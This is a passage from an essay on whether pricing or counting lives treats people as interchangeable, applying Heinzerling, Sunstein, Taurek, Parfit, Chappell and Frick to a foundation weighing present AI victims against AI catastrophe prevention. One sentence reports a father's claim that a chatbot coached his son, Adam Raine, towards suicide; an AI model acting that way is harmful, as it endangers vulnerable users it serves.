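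This criticism does not apply directly to the foundation with ten million dollars, because it has already decided to spend the money on saving people and is only comparing lives with other lives. The victims' programme costs $50,000 for each life it saves, but that figure is not the foundation's estimate of what a life is worth. To put a price on a life, the foundation would have to name a sum above which it would rather keep the money than save someone. Governments do have to decide something like this, since they can nearly always make a rule on pollution or chatbots stricter at somebody's expense. So most of the argument about pricing lives has been about regulation.

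### The killer and the polluter

Lisa Heinzerling objected to regulators valuing some lives below others, and also to their pricing any life in advance. She imagines someone who would pay $10 million to see an innocent person dead. Federal agencies at the time valued a life at between $2.5 million and $5.8 million, so by their figures the killer would gain more than the victim lost. Nobody thinks this entitles him to shoot. Yet it has become common to argue that a factory owner whose emissions will kill somebody may carry on if stopping would cost more than the death is worth in money, even though the owner would also be killing an innocent person.

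Courts also put a monetary value on a death when they award damages to a family. Heinzerling accepts this because the victim is already dead and the family would get nothing if the court refused to set a figure. But a regulator who sets a figure before anyone has died is deciding whether to let the death happen.

She thinks people tolerate the regulator's reasoning because analysts describe the victim as a "statistical" person, who is "no one's sister, or daughter, or mother". She argues that neither of the term's two possible meanings justifies the difference in treatment. A statistical life may be a real life that somebody will lose, although we cannot say whose and the estimate may be wrong. The term may instead refer to no life at all, only to the sum of many small risks.

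Heinzerling argues that if a statistical life is a real life, the victim's right not to be harmed cannot depend on whether we know her name. She also doubts that names matter as much as people suppose. When somebody put cyanide in capsules of the painkiller Tylenol in 1982, the public was alarmed even though nobody knew who would swallow them, yet people in big cities walk past hungry beggars they can see. She suspects that we help those we can identify *with*, which lets race and class decide who gets help. If the estimate is uncertain, the analyst should adjust the probability of death rather than the value of the person. An analyst who believes that nobody will die should use a figure of zero instead of $5 million.

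Heinzerling makes this argument on behalf of people whom nobody can name, which is a problem for critics who want to use it for Angela Lipps. If a regulator may not discount a woman's life because she is unidentified, a funder may not rank her below Lipps for that reason either. A catastrophe caused by AI would also be a harm that some people do to others. Its victims would have the same right not to suffer it as Adam Raine had not to be coached towards suicide, as his father says he was.

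Her argument also applies to people in the future. In *The Temporal Dimension in Environmental Law*, Heinzerling (2001) attacked the federal practice of discounting, which reduces the value of a life by a fixed percentage for every year before a rule saves it. She argued that a rule benefits people from the day it lowers their risk, and that a slow disease has to be prevented long before a doctor can detect it. Discounting would make a large difference to AI victims. At 7 per cent a year, a rate American agencies often use, 800 expected deaths in 2050 count as only 158 today, so the victims' programme, with its 200 lives, would come first. Anyone who accepts Heinzerling's case against discounting has to give up this reason for putting present victims first.

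She includes people who do not yet exist among those whom environmental law protects, but this gives longtermists only limited support. She means people who will be born and then exposed to a chemical that has stayed in the soil. Someone who is never born because humanity has died out is not exposed to anything. Her argument therefore covers a child born in 2040 whom an AI system kills in 2050, but not the ten quadrillion possible people in Bostrom's estimate.

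The comparison with the killer has a weakness, because he wants his victim dead and the factory owner does not. Almost everything people do also puts others at some risk. A firm that runs 50,000 delivery vans can be fairly sure that one of them will eventually kill someone, and it could prevent this by making no deliveries. If everyone had an absolute right not to be exposed to such risks, nobody could drive.

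In *Priceless* (2004), Heinzerling and the economist Frank Ackerman wrote that calling life priceless does not commit a government to unlimited spending on it. They thought turning deaths into dollars was a poor way to decide how much protection people should get, and they preferred rules that require factories to install the best pollution controls available. This is sensible, but an official still has to decide when a control is too expensive to count as available, and she is then weighing cost against safety without writing down the figures.

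### A price for a risk

Defenders of cost-benefit analysis rely on the other meaning of "statistical life", on which they price only a risk. Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying from something in their drinking water, and each would pay $100 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million, and removing the risk prevents one expected death. The *value of a statistical life* is the total that a population would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death:

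Value of a statistical life = payment per person ÷ reduction in risk = $100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10 million

Each person in this example has paid for a small reduction in risk, much as they would by buying a cycle helmet. Nobody has agreed to die for $10 million. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) write in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* that the figure is "emphatically not the value of a human life". We also cannot scale it up to large risks. A woman who would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death probably could not raise $5 million to avoid a 50% risk, and she might not accept a 50% risk for any sum.

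Heinzerling replies that analysts say they are pricing risk but act as if they had priced life. She points out that they add nothing for the death itself, although she considers being put at risk and dying separate injuries. They also discount from the date the victim would probably die, but if they are valuing only risk, they should discount from the date of exposure.

Her best example is the Food and Drug Administration's rule on mammograms. The agency started by valuing a life at $5 million, a figure that came mostly from studies of male manual workers aged about 30. Such a man could expect to live another 44.2 years, so the agency spread the money over those years at 7 per cent interest and got $368,000 a year. After a further adjustment for disability, it valued each year of good health at $373,000 and used this figure for women with breast cancer.

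The complaint that analysts leave out the death is the weakest part of this reply. The woman pays $100 to reduce her risk because dying would be so bad for her, so adding the value of her death would count the same loss twice. It would not count her family's loss twice, and they may have a complaint. The mammogram rule is harder to defend. The extra pay a young man wants for risking an accident at work is very weak evidence of what a woman would pay to avoid dying of cancer. An analyst who uses his figure for her is treating it as the value of a year of anyone's life.

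Cass Sunstein, a law professor who ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations from 2009 to 2012, also thinks that using one figure for every risk makes little sense. But he defends the method, most fully in *Valuing Life* (2014), by asking who pays for the protection. If the households in the example would each pay up to $100 to clean up their water and the government makes them pay $150, it forces them to buy something they think costs too much, when some of them may need the money for rent or a dentist. Sunstein argues that this serves neither their welfare nor their autonomy. He uses the critics' appeal to dignity against them, because respecting people includes respecting how they balance their own risks against everything else they want.

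Sunstein concedes that cases are harder when the people a rule protects do not bear its cost. A poor family living next to a power station might offer little for cleaner air only because it has little money. If the power company's shareholders pay instead, the family could gain a lot from a rule that fails a cost-benefit test.

Both kinds of case occur with AI. Adults who subscribe to a chatbot and would pay for better safeguards through their subscriptions are in roughly the same position as the water users. But Lipps never bought face-recognition software and got nothing from it, so what she would have paid to avoid a false match hardly matters. Heinzerling's objection to pricing is strongest in cases like hers, where one party benefits and another bears the risk.

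Defenders of the value of a statistical life also find it hard to be both egalitarian and consistent. If the figure is only what people would pay to reduce a risk, it ought to be lower for the poor. When people would pay $100 to cut their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, their statistical life is worth $10 million. For people who can spare only $20, it is worth $2 million. American agencies generally avoid this result by using one figure for rich and poor, and the EPA also dropped its discount for age. But people differ in what they will pay for safety, so a single figure looks much more like the value of a life than the price of a risk.

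### Lives without a price

In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the deaths that some of its air-pollution rules prevent. It had previously valued each life at roughly $11.7 million, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life*. People who think pricing lives degrades them might have welcomed the change.

In the analysis accompanying a rule on gas turbines, the EPA (2026) said it would stop "monetizing" the benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles of soot until it had more confidence in its models, though it would still estimate emissions in tons. It wrote that its past estimates of these benefits had given the public "a false sense of precision." It cited doubts about how many deaths a given amount of pollution causes, what money value to give those deaths, and whether low concentrations do any harm, but did not claim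 that lives are above price.

The same analysis estimates that the rule will save turbine operators between $33.8 million and $87 million overall, at a 3 per cent discount rate, but it lists premature death, asthma attacks and bronchitis as health effects without giving numbers for any of them. The omission probably made little difference to the turbine rule, which the EPA expected to cut nitrogen oxides by at most 296 tons in 2032. It would matter far more for a rule like the stricter soot limit that the EPA adopted in 2024. Hubbell and Krupnick quote the agency's forecast that this limit would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths in 2032. They warn that when an analysis puts no monetary value on deaths, officials cannot compare them with costs and will tend to issue rules that are too weak.

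Few people saw the change as a mark of respect. The New York Times ran the headline "Trump's E.P.A. Has Put a Value on Human Life: Zero Dollars", which Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026) quotes as an example of fierce criticism. Even Human Rights Watch objected to removing the price, warning in *US Will Stop Considering Pollution's Cost to Health* (2026) that the decision could weaken standards and endanger people exposed to toxic pollution. The EPA told AP that it "absolutely remains committed" to protecting human health, and its head, Lee Zeldin, said it would still consider lives saved when setting limits.

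By August the practice had spread, according to Mother Jones' *Trump's EPA is using this sneaky tactic to let nasty industries* (2026), a critical opinion article. Its examples include the repeal of one vehicle emissions rule, the delay of another, and new rules for power stations and wood products. It also says that the agency no longer estimates how many deaths its rules would prevent, and calls Zeldin's assurance false. Economists outside the agency still do such calculations. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that the extra air pollution from repealing standards for cars and power stations will cost about $780 billion, on top of the damage to the climate.

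The EPA stopped putting a price on the deaths a rule would prevent and also stopped counting them, but it could have done the first without the second. It could have reported that a rule would cost $50 million and prevent 12 deaths, without pricing those deaths, and left Zeldin to defend his decision in public. If he had rejected the rule, critics would have calculated that he had refused to spend about $4.2 million per life. That would not have shown that he considered lives and dollars interchangeable, just as parents who cannot afford a treatment have not put a price on their child.

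Heinzerling's remarks on uncertainty apply to the EPA's reason for leaving out deaths. An agency that doubts its estimate of deaths should adjust the probabilities or report a range. Leaving the deaths out has the same effect as assuming there will be none, even though the EPA's own analysis links soot to premature death.

Yet lives without a price can be well protected if nothing else in the decision has a price either. In 2001 the Supreme Court held, in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations*, that the EPA must set its national limits on pollutants such as soot on the basis of health and may not consider cost. The 2024 soot limit is one of these, and in June 2026 a federal appeals court refused the Trump administration's request to revoke it (King, 2026, *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule*). When a decision does depend on adding up values, anything without a number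 tends to be left out. The foundation could write a moving page about Lipps's six months in jail, say that no figure could capture them, and then fund whichever programme prevents the most deaths. Her time in jail would then be left out of the calculation, like the asthma patients in the turbine analysis.

### Shooting down an airliner

German courts have had to apply dignity directly, because the first article of the German constitution makes human dignity inviolable. In 2005, with the attacks of 11 September 2001 in mind, Germany passed an Aviation Security Act. It allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down an airliner if somebody meant to use it to kill people and nothing else would stop them. Several frequent flyers complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which struck the provision down in February 2006.

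The court reasoned that the passengers and crew cannot save themselves. A state that kills them to protect people on the ground treats them as mere objects of its rescue operation and denies them the worth that every human being has. The court held that the constitution protects a life however short it will be, in answer to defenders of the law who argued that the passengers would die within minutes anyway. It also rejected as unrealistic the idea that people consent to being shot down when they board a plane. The state must protect the people on the ground, but only by lawful means. The reasoning would be the same if shooting down a plane with a hundred passengers would save 50,000 people in a stadium.

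A plane with nobody on board but the attackers raised no problem of dignity, because they have created the danger and could end it by turning away. (The court struck down the provision for that case too, because it held that the constitution did not let the armed forces use military weapons in this way.)

An ethics commission advising the German transport ministry had to decide how far this reasoning applies to automated cars. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the same court, chaired the commission, which reported in 2017. Its ninth rule forbids cars to distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition when an accident is unavoidable, and forbids offsetting victims against one another. A car therefore may not swerve into one bystander to save three people in its path. But under the same rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

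The commission reconciled these two statements by considering when the engineers make their choice. Suppose they can install either of two braking programs, and expect 30 deaths a year with one and 20 with the other. Nobody yet knows who will be hit. If the safer program lowers every road user's risk equally, it is in everyone's interest, including that of the 20 people who will die, so the engineers have not sacrificed any of them to the rest. But once a car is heading toward particular people, a program that would make it hit a bystander can no longer be in that bystander's interest.

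The commission also considered emergencies in which several people are already in danger and the only question is how many can survive. It thought it reasonable in these cases to choose the course in which the fewest people die, but its members did not fully agree and asked for further study.

That last situation is the closest to AI triage. None of the features that decided the airliner case are present when a funder leaves someone unaided. The air force, like the judge in Strudler's thought experiment, would itself inflict the wrong on people who have a claim not to suffer it. The foundation only chooses whom to rescue, as the battlefield surgeon does. The Aviation Security Act would also have legally authorized killing innocent people, while a grant decision doesn't authorize harming anyone.

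Neither the foundation nor the air force needs anyone to die. The air force would still achieve its aim if the passengers could all parachute to safety. Any moral difference between the two cases must therefore rest mainly on the difference between killing people and not rescuing them. Someone who thinks that this difference matters little, as many utilitarians do, has reason to reject the airliner judgment and can't then cite it in support of an objection to triage.

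A funder most resembles the air force when it withdraws help that people already depend on. If the foundation had paid for a crisis line for years and stopped overnight to fund AI safety, it would be acting a little like a doctor who takes one patient off a ventilator to give it to another, which Germany's 2022 triage law forbade. The resemblance would be much weaker if the foundation gave a few months' notice so that another donor could step in.

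### Is dignity too vague?

The bioethicist Ruth Macklin called dignity "a useless concept" in the *British Medical Journal* in 2003. She argued that people who appeal to it either mean respect for persons and their autonomy, which medical ethics already required, or mean nothing definite. Both sides of a dispute often invoke dignity. Oregon named its assisted dying law the Death with Dignity Act, while many opponents of assisted dying say the practice violates the dignity of the sick. The same could happen here if critics cite the dignity of Lipps and longtermists answer that the 8 billion people in danger have dignity too.

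Much of this complaint is fair, but it applies more to the word "dignity" than to Kant's definition. If dignity means having no equivalent, we can ask whether someone is treating a person's death as if a gain elsewhere made up for it. Heinzerling's killer plainly is, since he thinks his $10 million makes up for the death, and so is the hospital that funds fertility treatment by letting a patient die. Opponents also argue over "equality" and "fairness", and few people want to give up those words.

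Kant's definition of dignity, as having no equivalent, is more precise but settles less. It rules out thinking of the 800 people the foundation expects to save as making up for the 200 it leaves unaided. It doesn't determine which programme to fund, because each of the 800 is also without equivalent. The foundation could fund the catastrophe programme, regard each of the 200 deaths as a loss that nothing replaces, and still satisfy the definition. Critics who object to the ranking itself on grounds of dignity have to show that a funder who adds people up is already treating them as replaceable.

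## Whether counting lives treats people as interchangeable

Something is *fungible* if an equivalent can replace it without any loss that matters. If you lend a friend a ten-dollar bill and she repays you with a different one, you have lost nothing. A widow who loses her wedding ring and buys an exact copy still has reason to be sad, because the ring was not fungible to her. Critics who say that expected-value ranking treats people only as units of value mean that the funder thinks of people as fungible, like the bills.

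To test this, we have to separate three beliefs that a funder might hold:

- People have equal worth.
- More lives outweigh fewer, so other things being equal he should save the larger number.
- One person's gain makes good another person's loss, so once the larger number are safe, nothing that matters is missing.

A funder treats people as interchangeable only if he believes that one person's gain makes up for another's loss. A firefighter who has time to reach only one bedroom goes to the one with two children rather than the one with a single child. She believes that more lives outweigh fewer, but she would never tell the dead child's parents that the two survivors made up for their child's death. The blog post *equal vs identical value* (2009) draws the same distinction: "To outweigh a harm is not to (normatively) cancel it".

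### Saving people and saving paintings

Suppose you have a supply of a drug, and six strangers will die without it. One of them needs the whole supply, and each of the other five needs only a fifth. Most people think you should save the five. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, disagreed. If he had no special tie to any of the six, he would toss a coin, giving each of them an even chance. He would do the same with 50 people on one side and one on the other.

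Taurek calls the person who needs the whole supply David, and asks what David may do if he owns the drug. Surely he may keep it. If somebody tells him that five deaths are worse than one, he can ask, "Worse for whom?" His own death would be worse for him, and the others' deaths would be worse for them. Taurek cannot find a satisfactory meaning for the claim that one outcome is simply worse, without being worse for anyone in particular. He then argues that if David may save himself, anyone else who owns the drug may take David's side and save him. Taurek concludes that nobody has a duty to save the five just because there are five of them.

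He also refused to add up different people's losses. Any number of people can have a mild headache without anyone having a migraine, and none of the five would lose more by dying than David would.

Taurek's comparison of people with objects is the part of his argument most useful to critics of expected-value ranking. If a fire threatened six objects that he valued equally, five in one room and one in another, he would save the five because together they are worth five times as much to him as the one. He thought that people who wanted him to count lives were asking him to value human beings in the same way. Taurek said that he cared about "the loss to the individual" and not "the loss of the individual". When a man loses his arm, it matters because he will miss it, whereas if an arm breaks off Michelangelo's *Pietà*, the loss is ours and not the statue's.

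This contrast is important, but it doesn't show that counting makes people fungible. Suppose the six objects are paintings by six different artists. A curator who saves five won't think they make up for the one that burned, since none of them is like it. She has counted paintings she regards as irreplaceable. Taurek's real challenge to people who count is to say who suffers the total loss, if no single person does. That is a reason to doubt that more lives outweigh fewer, but it isn't evidence that people who believe they do also think gains make up for losses.

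Taurek's view also supports the critics less than they might want. He said what he would do without claiming that everybody must do the same, and he thought that a private owner of the drug wrongs no one by giving it to either side. A donor who accepts his view may therefore fund either the victims' programme or the catastrophe programme. Tossing a coin between them would not give people equal chances, because each of the 200 would have one chance in two of being rescued, while everyone else would have one in 20 million.

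Taurek allowed for counting in one kind of case. A volcano threatens an island, with many people stranded at the north end and a handful at the south, and a coastguard captain must decide where to sail first. If the islanders own the ship together, and none of them knew beforehand where he would be when the volcano erupted, they could all have agreed to save the larger number, because that policy gave each of them the best chance of survival. The captain should then go north, and he can justify this to the people in the south by pointing to the agreement, without telling them that their deaths are the lesser evil.

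But if the people in the south live there permanently, they know the policy will never favour them. Taurek thought they could reasonably hold out for better terms. Chatbot users already in a suicidal crisis are like these southerners, because they know whether the policy favours them.

A foundation is more like the islanders in Taurek's last example, who offer to send their ship to a poorer island that has none. Nobody there has a right to the ship, but its owners want to show equal concern for everyone. Taurek doubted that always heading for the more crowded port would show equal concern, any more than rescuing people in order of IQ would.

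The philosopher Véronique Munoz-Dardé also denies that individuals have any obvious duty to save the greater number. She thinks numbers seem to matter in social policy because of what each of us can reasonably claim from others, and sums up her view as "numbers don't count, people do". On this view, Angela Lipps might have a strong claim on the state that jailed her, however small her group is. Her claim on a foundation that had nothing to do with her arrest is less clear.

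### Parfit's reply

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, rejected each step of this. David may put his own life first because it is his own, but a stranger holding the drug doesn't have that reason. Most of us think a man may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life. Parfit pointed out that if other people could make the same choice on his behalf, a bystander who could save either one stranger's arm or another stranger's life, without sacrificing anything herself, would be free to save the arm. Taurek accepted this, but Parfit thought few other people would.

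Parfit also saw no mystery in adding up suffering. Someone who has 50 headaches suffers more than someone who has one, and 50 people with one headache each suffer about as much in total as one person who has all 50. C. S. Lewis had argued, much like Taurek, that when two people have toothache nobody feels twice the pain, so a million sufferers add nothing to the suffering of one. Parfit asked why Lewis, who counted only pain felt by a single person, didn't also require it to be felt at a single moment. That requirement would make a long illness no worse than its worst second.

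Parfit took Taurek to be committed to the view that harm to one person is as bad as equal harm to any number of people. On that view, an AI catastrophe that killed all 8 billion of us would be no worse than the death of one chatbot user. This is very hard to believe, which is probably the best reason to think that numbers count.

Parfit granted that tossing a coin had some merit, because it would give David a chance. David doesn't deserve to die, and Parfit called it "a kind of natural injustice" that the other five should outweigh him. But tossing a coin would only transfer the bad luck to someone else. This concession, made in a footnote, helps to rebut the charge that counting lives treats people as interchangeable. Parfit would save the five, but he still regarded David's death as a misfortune that their survival did not remove.

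Taurek ended his article by doubting that a policy of saving the larger number could reflect equal concern for each person. Parfit ended his own article by replying, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

Parfit's argument about the five and David does not settle every comparison between a few people and many. He thought that we might have to save one person from a great harm rather than many people from much smaller ones, if that person would otherwise be worst off. We can describe the catastrophe programme as saving 800 lives in expectation, but also as giving 8 billion people a benefit that each of them would hardly notice. If we compare individuals one at a time, each chatbot user in crisis gains far more from the victims' programme than anyone gains from the catastrophe programme. This may be a good reason to favour the users. But that reason depends on how much each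 person stands to gain, and a funder who overlooked it would have made a mistake about fairness without treating anyone as replaceable.

### Connie and the two poison victims

Some people who count lives do treat people as interchangeable. *Value Receptacles* (Chappell 2015) describes one of them, Connie the Consequentialist, who has enough antivenom for only one of two poison victims. She will do the same amount of good whichever she saves. With both of them pleading in front of her, she feels completely indifferent, as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens.

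Chappell is a utilitarian, so he also wants to produce as much welfare as possible, but he thinks Connie is making a deep moral mistake. Someone with the right attitude would be torn, because she would have one reason to save the first victim and a separate, equally strong reason to save the second, and could act on only one.

Chappell thinks Connie goes wrong because she ultimately wants only the largest possible total, and cares about each victim only as a contribution to it. He calls this *token-monistic utilitarianism*, because it values only the total for its own sake. He proposes a *token-pluralistic* version, on which each person's welfare matters separately and for its own sake, so your happiness and Lipps's are distinct values.

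The two versions rank programmes the same way, because 800 separate values still outweigh 200 if each person's welfare has equal weight. But Chappell's utilitarian regards each of the 200 deaths as the loss of something she wanted for its own sake. In a later essay, *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons*, he adds that she feels a different loss depending on who is harmed. She can compare lives without treating one as a substitute for another.

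The philosopher Seth Lazar objected that nobody could have Connie's attitude, because total welfare is just everyone's welfare taken together, and anyone who values the total for its own sake must value the parts in the same way. He concluded that the charge of fungibility applies only to a straw man. In *Constitutive Instrumentality*, Chappell (2018) replied that we often have this attitude to some pleasures. Someone who wants a foot massage has no separate desire for each foot to be massaged, because she wants the pleasure and doesn't mind which foot it comes from.

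If Lazar were right, the critics would be accusing funders of something impossible. The accusation makes sense on Chappell's answer, but the critics still need evidence that a particular funder resembles Connie, and the funder's use of a ranking by numbers is not enough to show this.

Critics may find this answer too easy, because the 200 die whether or not the foundation regrets their deaths, and Chappell's utilitarian would make exactly the same grants as Connie. Both points are true, but premise 2 objects to the attitude that the ranking expresses, and the two funders have different attitudes. Critics who want the money to go elsewhere need a different argument.

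The difference can also show in what a foundation does besides making grants. Suppose the catastrophe programme were certain to save 800 people, and the trustees funded it. If they then looked for another donor for the victims' programme and published an honest account of what they had left undone, they would be treating the 200 deaths as losses. Reporting only 600 "net lives saved" in their annual report would instead treat those deaths as already made up for by the lives saved.

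### Equality doesn't decide it

Taurek thought that counting lives fails to show equal concern, while Parfit thought that equal concern was the reason to count them. In *Each Counts for One* (2024), the philosopher Daniel Muñoz argues that equality supports neither view.

He compares rescues to elections. Suppose you can save either Al alone or both Bob and Cait, and each of them votes for being saved. Under majority rule, Bob and Cait win by two votes to one, which matches Parfit's view. Under a unanimity rule, no option beats another unless everybody prefers it, so neither side wins and you may save either, which matches Taurek's view.

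Both rules satisfy *anonymity*, meaning the result doesn't change if voters swap names. If Al changed places with Bob, majority rule would still favour the pair, and unanimity would still favour no one. Neither rule gives anyone special power, unlike a rule that Al always gets his way. So Muñoz concludes that both treat people as equals.

Majority rule, unlike unanimity, is also *responsive*, which means that one extra vote can break a tie. If one person is in danger on each side and 50 more join the group in the south, Taurek will still toss his coin. The philosopher Frances Kamm argues that he has then failed to give the newcomers equal consideration, because their presence makes no difference to what he does. Muñoz replies that a two-thirds majority rule is not responsive either, and nobody thinks that it treats voters unequally. He also points out that unanimity gives each person another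 kind of power, since anyone can turn a defeat into a tie.

Another of Kamm's arguments bears directly on fungibility:

1. Saving Bob and Cait is better than saving only Bob, because it is better for Cait and no worse for anyone else.
2. Saving only Bob is exactly as good as saving only Al, because the two outcomes differ only in who survives.
3. So saving Bob and Cait is better than saving only Al.

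To get from the first two steps to the third, we have to put Al in Bob's place. Muñoz argues that this is legitimate only if exchanging one man's death for the other's leaves no difference that matters, which would make their lives fungible. Taurek can answer that the two deaths are *on a par*. Neither is worse, but they are bad in different ways, because one is a loss to Al and the other is a loss to Bob. Saving Bob and Cait instead of Bob alone makes nobody worse off, but saving them instead of Al means that Al dies.

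The critics are therefore right about this argument for counting lives, but people who favor counting don't have to rely on it. Muñoz notes that Kamm and Parfit themselves regard different people's lives as on a par. Someone can also believe that more lives outweigh fewer without deriving this from anything else, as most people probably do.

If Muñoz is right, critics cannot infer from the foundation's counting that it denies the 200 their equal worth, and defenders cannot infer that somebody who refuses to count thinks less of the 800. Muñoz finds Taurek's view "extreme, bordering on incredible", but suspects that no argument from neutral premises will show whether numbers count. Two decent people could then agree that all six patients matter equally and still disagree about whom to treat.

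### Containers of value

Everyone in these examples already exists, whereas most of the catastrophe programme's expected value comes from people who don't yet exist. According to Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, the most common argument for making extinction a global priority also rests on these future people. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called ending humanity "the greatest of conceivable crimes" for this kind of reason.

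A funder can count those lives in the same sum as the 200 only by accepting Bostrom's further premise that creating a good life can balance the loss of an existing one.

Torres argues in *A Harmful Idea* that, on this premise, the death of your best friend is no worse than the non-birth of Jack, a person who was never conceived, apart from the grief of the people left behind. Torres thinks the two are not remotely comparable, and that the premise makes sense only if we are "fungible containers of value". A person would then matter because of the happiness she holds, and a new person with the same happiness would do just as well.

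Torres also compares two imaginary people. Joey hides a nuclear bomb in Manhattan that will go off in 1,000 years and kill a million people. Suzy builds a technology that will stop a million people from being born in 1,000 years. If all these lives are equally happy, someone who cares only about total value must regard the two acts as equally bad. Torres plausibly rejects that conclusion. The example also shows that critics of longtermism can care about the distant future, because Joey's victims will be real people who lose their lives.

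The charge that counting possible people turns the rest of us into containers needs some care, though. The philosopher Peter Singer described this attitude as acting as if it didn't matter that a receptacle broke, so long as there was another to pour the contents into. A longtermist who took Chappell's advice would deny thinking this. She would value your friend's life and Jack's life separately. If she let your friend die so that Jack and many others could exist, she would still regard the death as a loss that Jack's birth did nothing to repair, but she would believe that the new lives outweigh it.

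The distinction between outweighing a loss and making it good also applies here, but it is less reassuring. When the foundation lets 200 people die to save 800, each of the 800 has as much to lose as each of the 200, so we can answer Taurek's question, "Worse for whom?", by naming the 800. If the foundation had saved the 200 instead and humanity had died out, that would have been worse for 8 billion people, but not for Jack, who would have missed nothing because he would never have existed. The best argument against Taurek was that many people's losses are worse than one person's, and Jack would have had no loss to add.

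Chappell gives utilitarians a way to treat a death as worse than a missed birth. Most of us would not think it good if someone died in her prime and a slightly happier person took her place. He suggests that death is bad partly because it cuts off a person's plans, and someone who never existed had none. This may explain our reaction to a single replacement. It makes little difference to the foundation's calculation, because the ranking would change only if the thwarted plans made one death worse than five million missed births.

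### Frick's reasons to want humanity to survive

Some philosophers, including Johann Frick, want to prevent extinction without accepting this premise. Frick compares making people happy to keeping promises. If you make a promise, you have a reason to keep it, but no reason to make extra promises just so you can keep them. Similarly, we have reason to make people happy if they exist, but no reason to create people just so they can be happy. Frick thinks that anyone who wants to create people for the happiness they would add treats them as receptacles for it.

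Beard and Kaczmarek report that both Frick and Elizabeth Finneron-Burns assume that possible people cannot be harmed by never existing and so have no claim on us to create them. Both therefore deny that the loss of all those lives is part of what would make extinction wrong. (Beard and Kaczmarek themselves object to these arguments.)

Frick still thinks we should want humanity to survive, because he believes humanity has *final value*, or value for its own sake, as the wonders of nature do. Someone who values a species of whale wants it to continue, but doesn't have to think that each additional whale makes the world better. On this view, a funder can care about extinction without supposing that Jack's birth could balance your friend's death.

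This avoids turning people into containers, but *Why prevent human extinction?* (2024) argues that views which add such a value will inevitably run into conflicts. If humanity could survive only in misery, for example, its final value would be a reason to carry on, and the welfare of everyone alive would be a reason to stop. A chatbot user in crisis might also wonder why it is more respectful to let her die for the sake of humanity than for the sake of Jack, who is at least a person.

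Chappell objects that Frick confuses the question of whether we can have a reason to create somebody with the question of whether we value people separately or only as parts of a total. People become interchangeable if we value only the total, and we could make that mistake about people who already exist, as Connie does. We could also avoid it with people who do not exist yet, by wanting each of them to have a good life for their own sake.

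Chappell adds that Frick cannot easily deny that such reasons exist. Frick accepts that if a child would have a life of unrelieved misery, we have a reason not to create her, and that this reason is about her, even though she will never exist if we act on it. Chappell sees no principled ground for denying that we have a similar reason to create a happy child. He also finds the comparison between people and promises insulting to humanity. Breaking a promise is bad, but making and keeping one is no better than never making it. If people were like that, the best we could say of anyone's existence would be that it had done no harm.

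Chappell's argument about fungibility is stronger than Frick's, since we can value new lives without valuing only their sum. His case about what we have reason to do is weaker. Most people think that a couple who know their child would suffer terribly should not conceive, but that a couple who would have a happy child may choose not to. Frick needs a better defence of this difference, but failing to find one would not show that most people are mistaken.

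Even if there is some reason to create happy people, it might be much weaker than the reason to save existing ones. Bostrom's premise implies that the two reasons are equally strong. A person could be glad of every happy birth, agree with Chappell that this gladness is for the child's own sake, and still condemn a hospital that let a patient die to pay for fertility treatment.

### What each figure assumes

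The foundation's two figures for the catastrophe programme, 800 lives and about a billion, rest on different beliefs.

| Belief | Needed to rank 800 above 200? | Needed for the figure of a billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Living people have equal worth | Yes | Yes |
| More lives outweigh fewer | Yes | Yes |
| A tiny chance of saving very many people is worth its expected number of lives | Yes | Yes |
| Creating a good life counts as much as saving one | No | Yes |
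| One person's gain makes good another's loss | No | No |

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sorts views about extinction in a way that fits this division. On *equivalence views*, extinction is bad only because of what it does to the people who go through it. A funder who holds such a view can use the figure of 800, which counts only deaths, but not the figure of a billion. On *further-loss views*, extinction is also bad because of what would never happen afterwards. Bostrom and Frick both hold views of this kind, but only Bostrom's supports the figure of a billion lives. On Frick's view, the foundation would count 800 lives and the survival of something valuable, with no obvious way to add the two together.

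The container objection therefore applies to the figure of a billion but not to the figure of 800. It can change the order only if the foundation's estimate is too high, as with the tenfold error, which reduces the expected lives among the living to 80.

Even then, saying that possible people count for less will not help the critic much. The programme would still be worth 100 million possible lives, so it would again rank above the victims' programme if a possible life had even one 800,000th of the weight of an existing one. To keep present victims first, the critic has to hold that creating a life gives us practically no reason to let someone die, however many lives we could create.

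## What refusing to rank expresses

A foundation could refuse to compare the two groups and help the people whom AI is harming now. Its trustees might say that anyone who values life first helps the person in front of them. Defenders of expected value reply that the trustees have still ranked people, by putting 8 billion below 200, and that if a lower rank is an insult, the trustees have insulted almost everyone.

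### Rescue as a symbol

Jonsen (1986), in *Bentham in a box*, compared modern health planners with Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, who hoped to settle policy questions by calculation. The planners work out how much a heart operation or a new scanner helps patients, and whether the money would do more elsewhere. These calculations conflict with what Jonsen named the *rule of rescue*, the feeling that we must save an identified person in danger even where the same resources would save more lives by prevention.

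People feel a strong urge to help a victim they can identify. In *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims*, Daniels (2012) recalls that people sent $700,000 to the family of Jessica McClure, a child who fell down a Texas well in 1987. Hardly anyone sends money to cap the wells that other children will fall into next year. But the strength of the urge isn't enough to justify acting on it. In *How (Not) to Argue for the Rule of Rescue*, Verweij (2015) points out that we sympathise more easily with a nice-looking mother of two than with an unemployed single patient who has few friends, yet nobody thinks the mother deserves the hospital bed for that reason.

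The best justification treats rescue as a symbol. In *Tragic Choices* (1978), the law professors Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt argued that a society affirms that life is priceless when it rescues people at enormous expense, even though it cannot afford to act on that belief everywhere. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Lifesaving Programs* credits Calabresi and others with the related view that saving a trapped coal miner differs from investing in safety because the rescue maintains a public commitment to preserving life.

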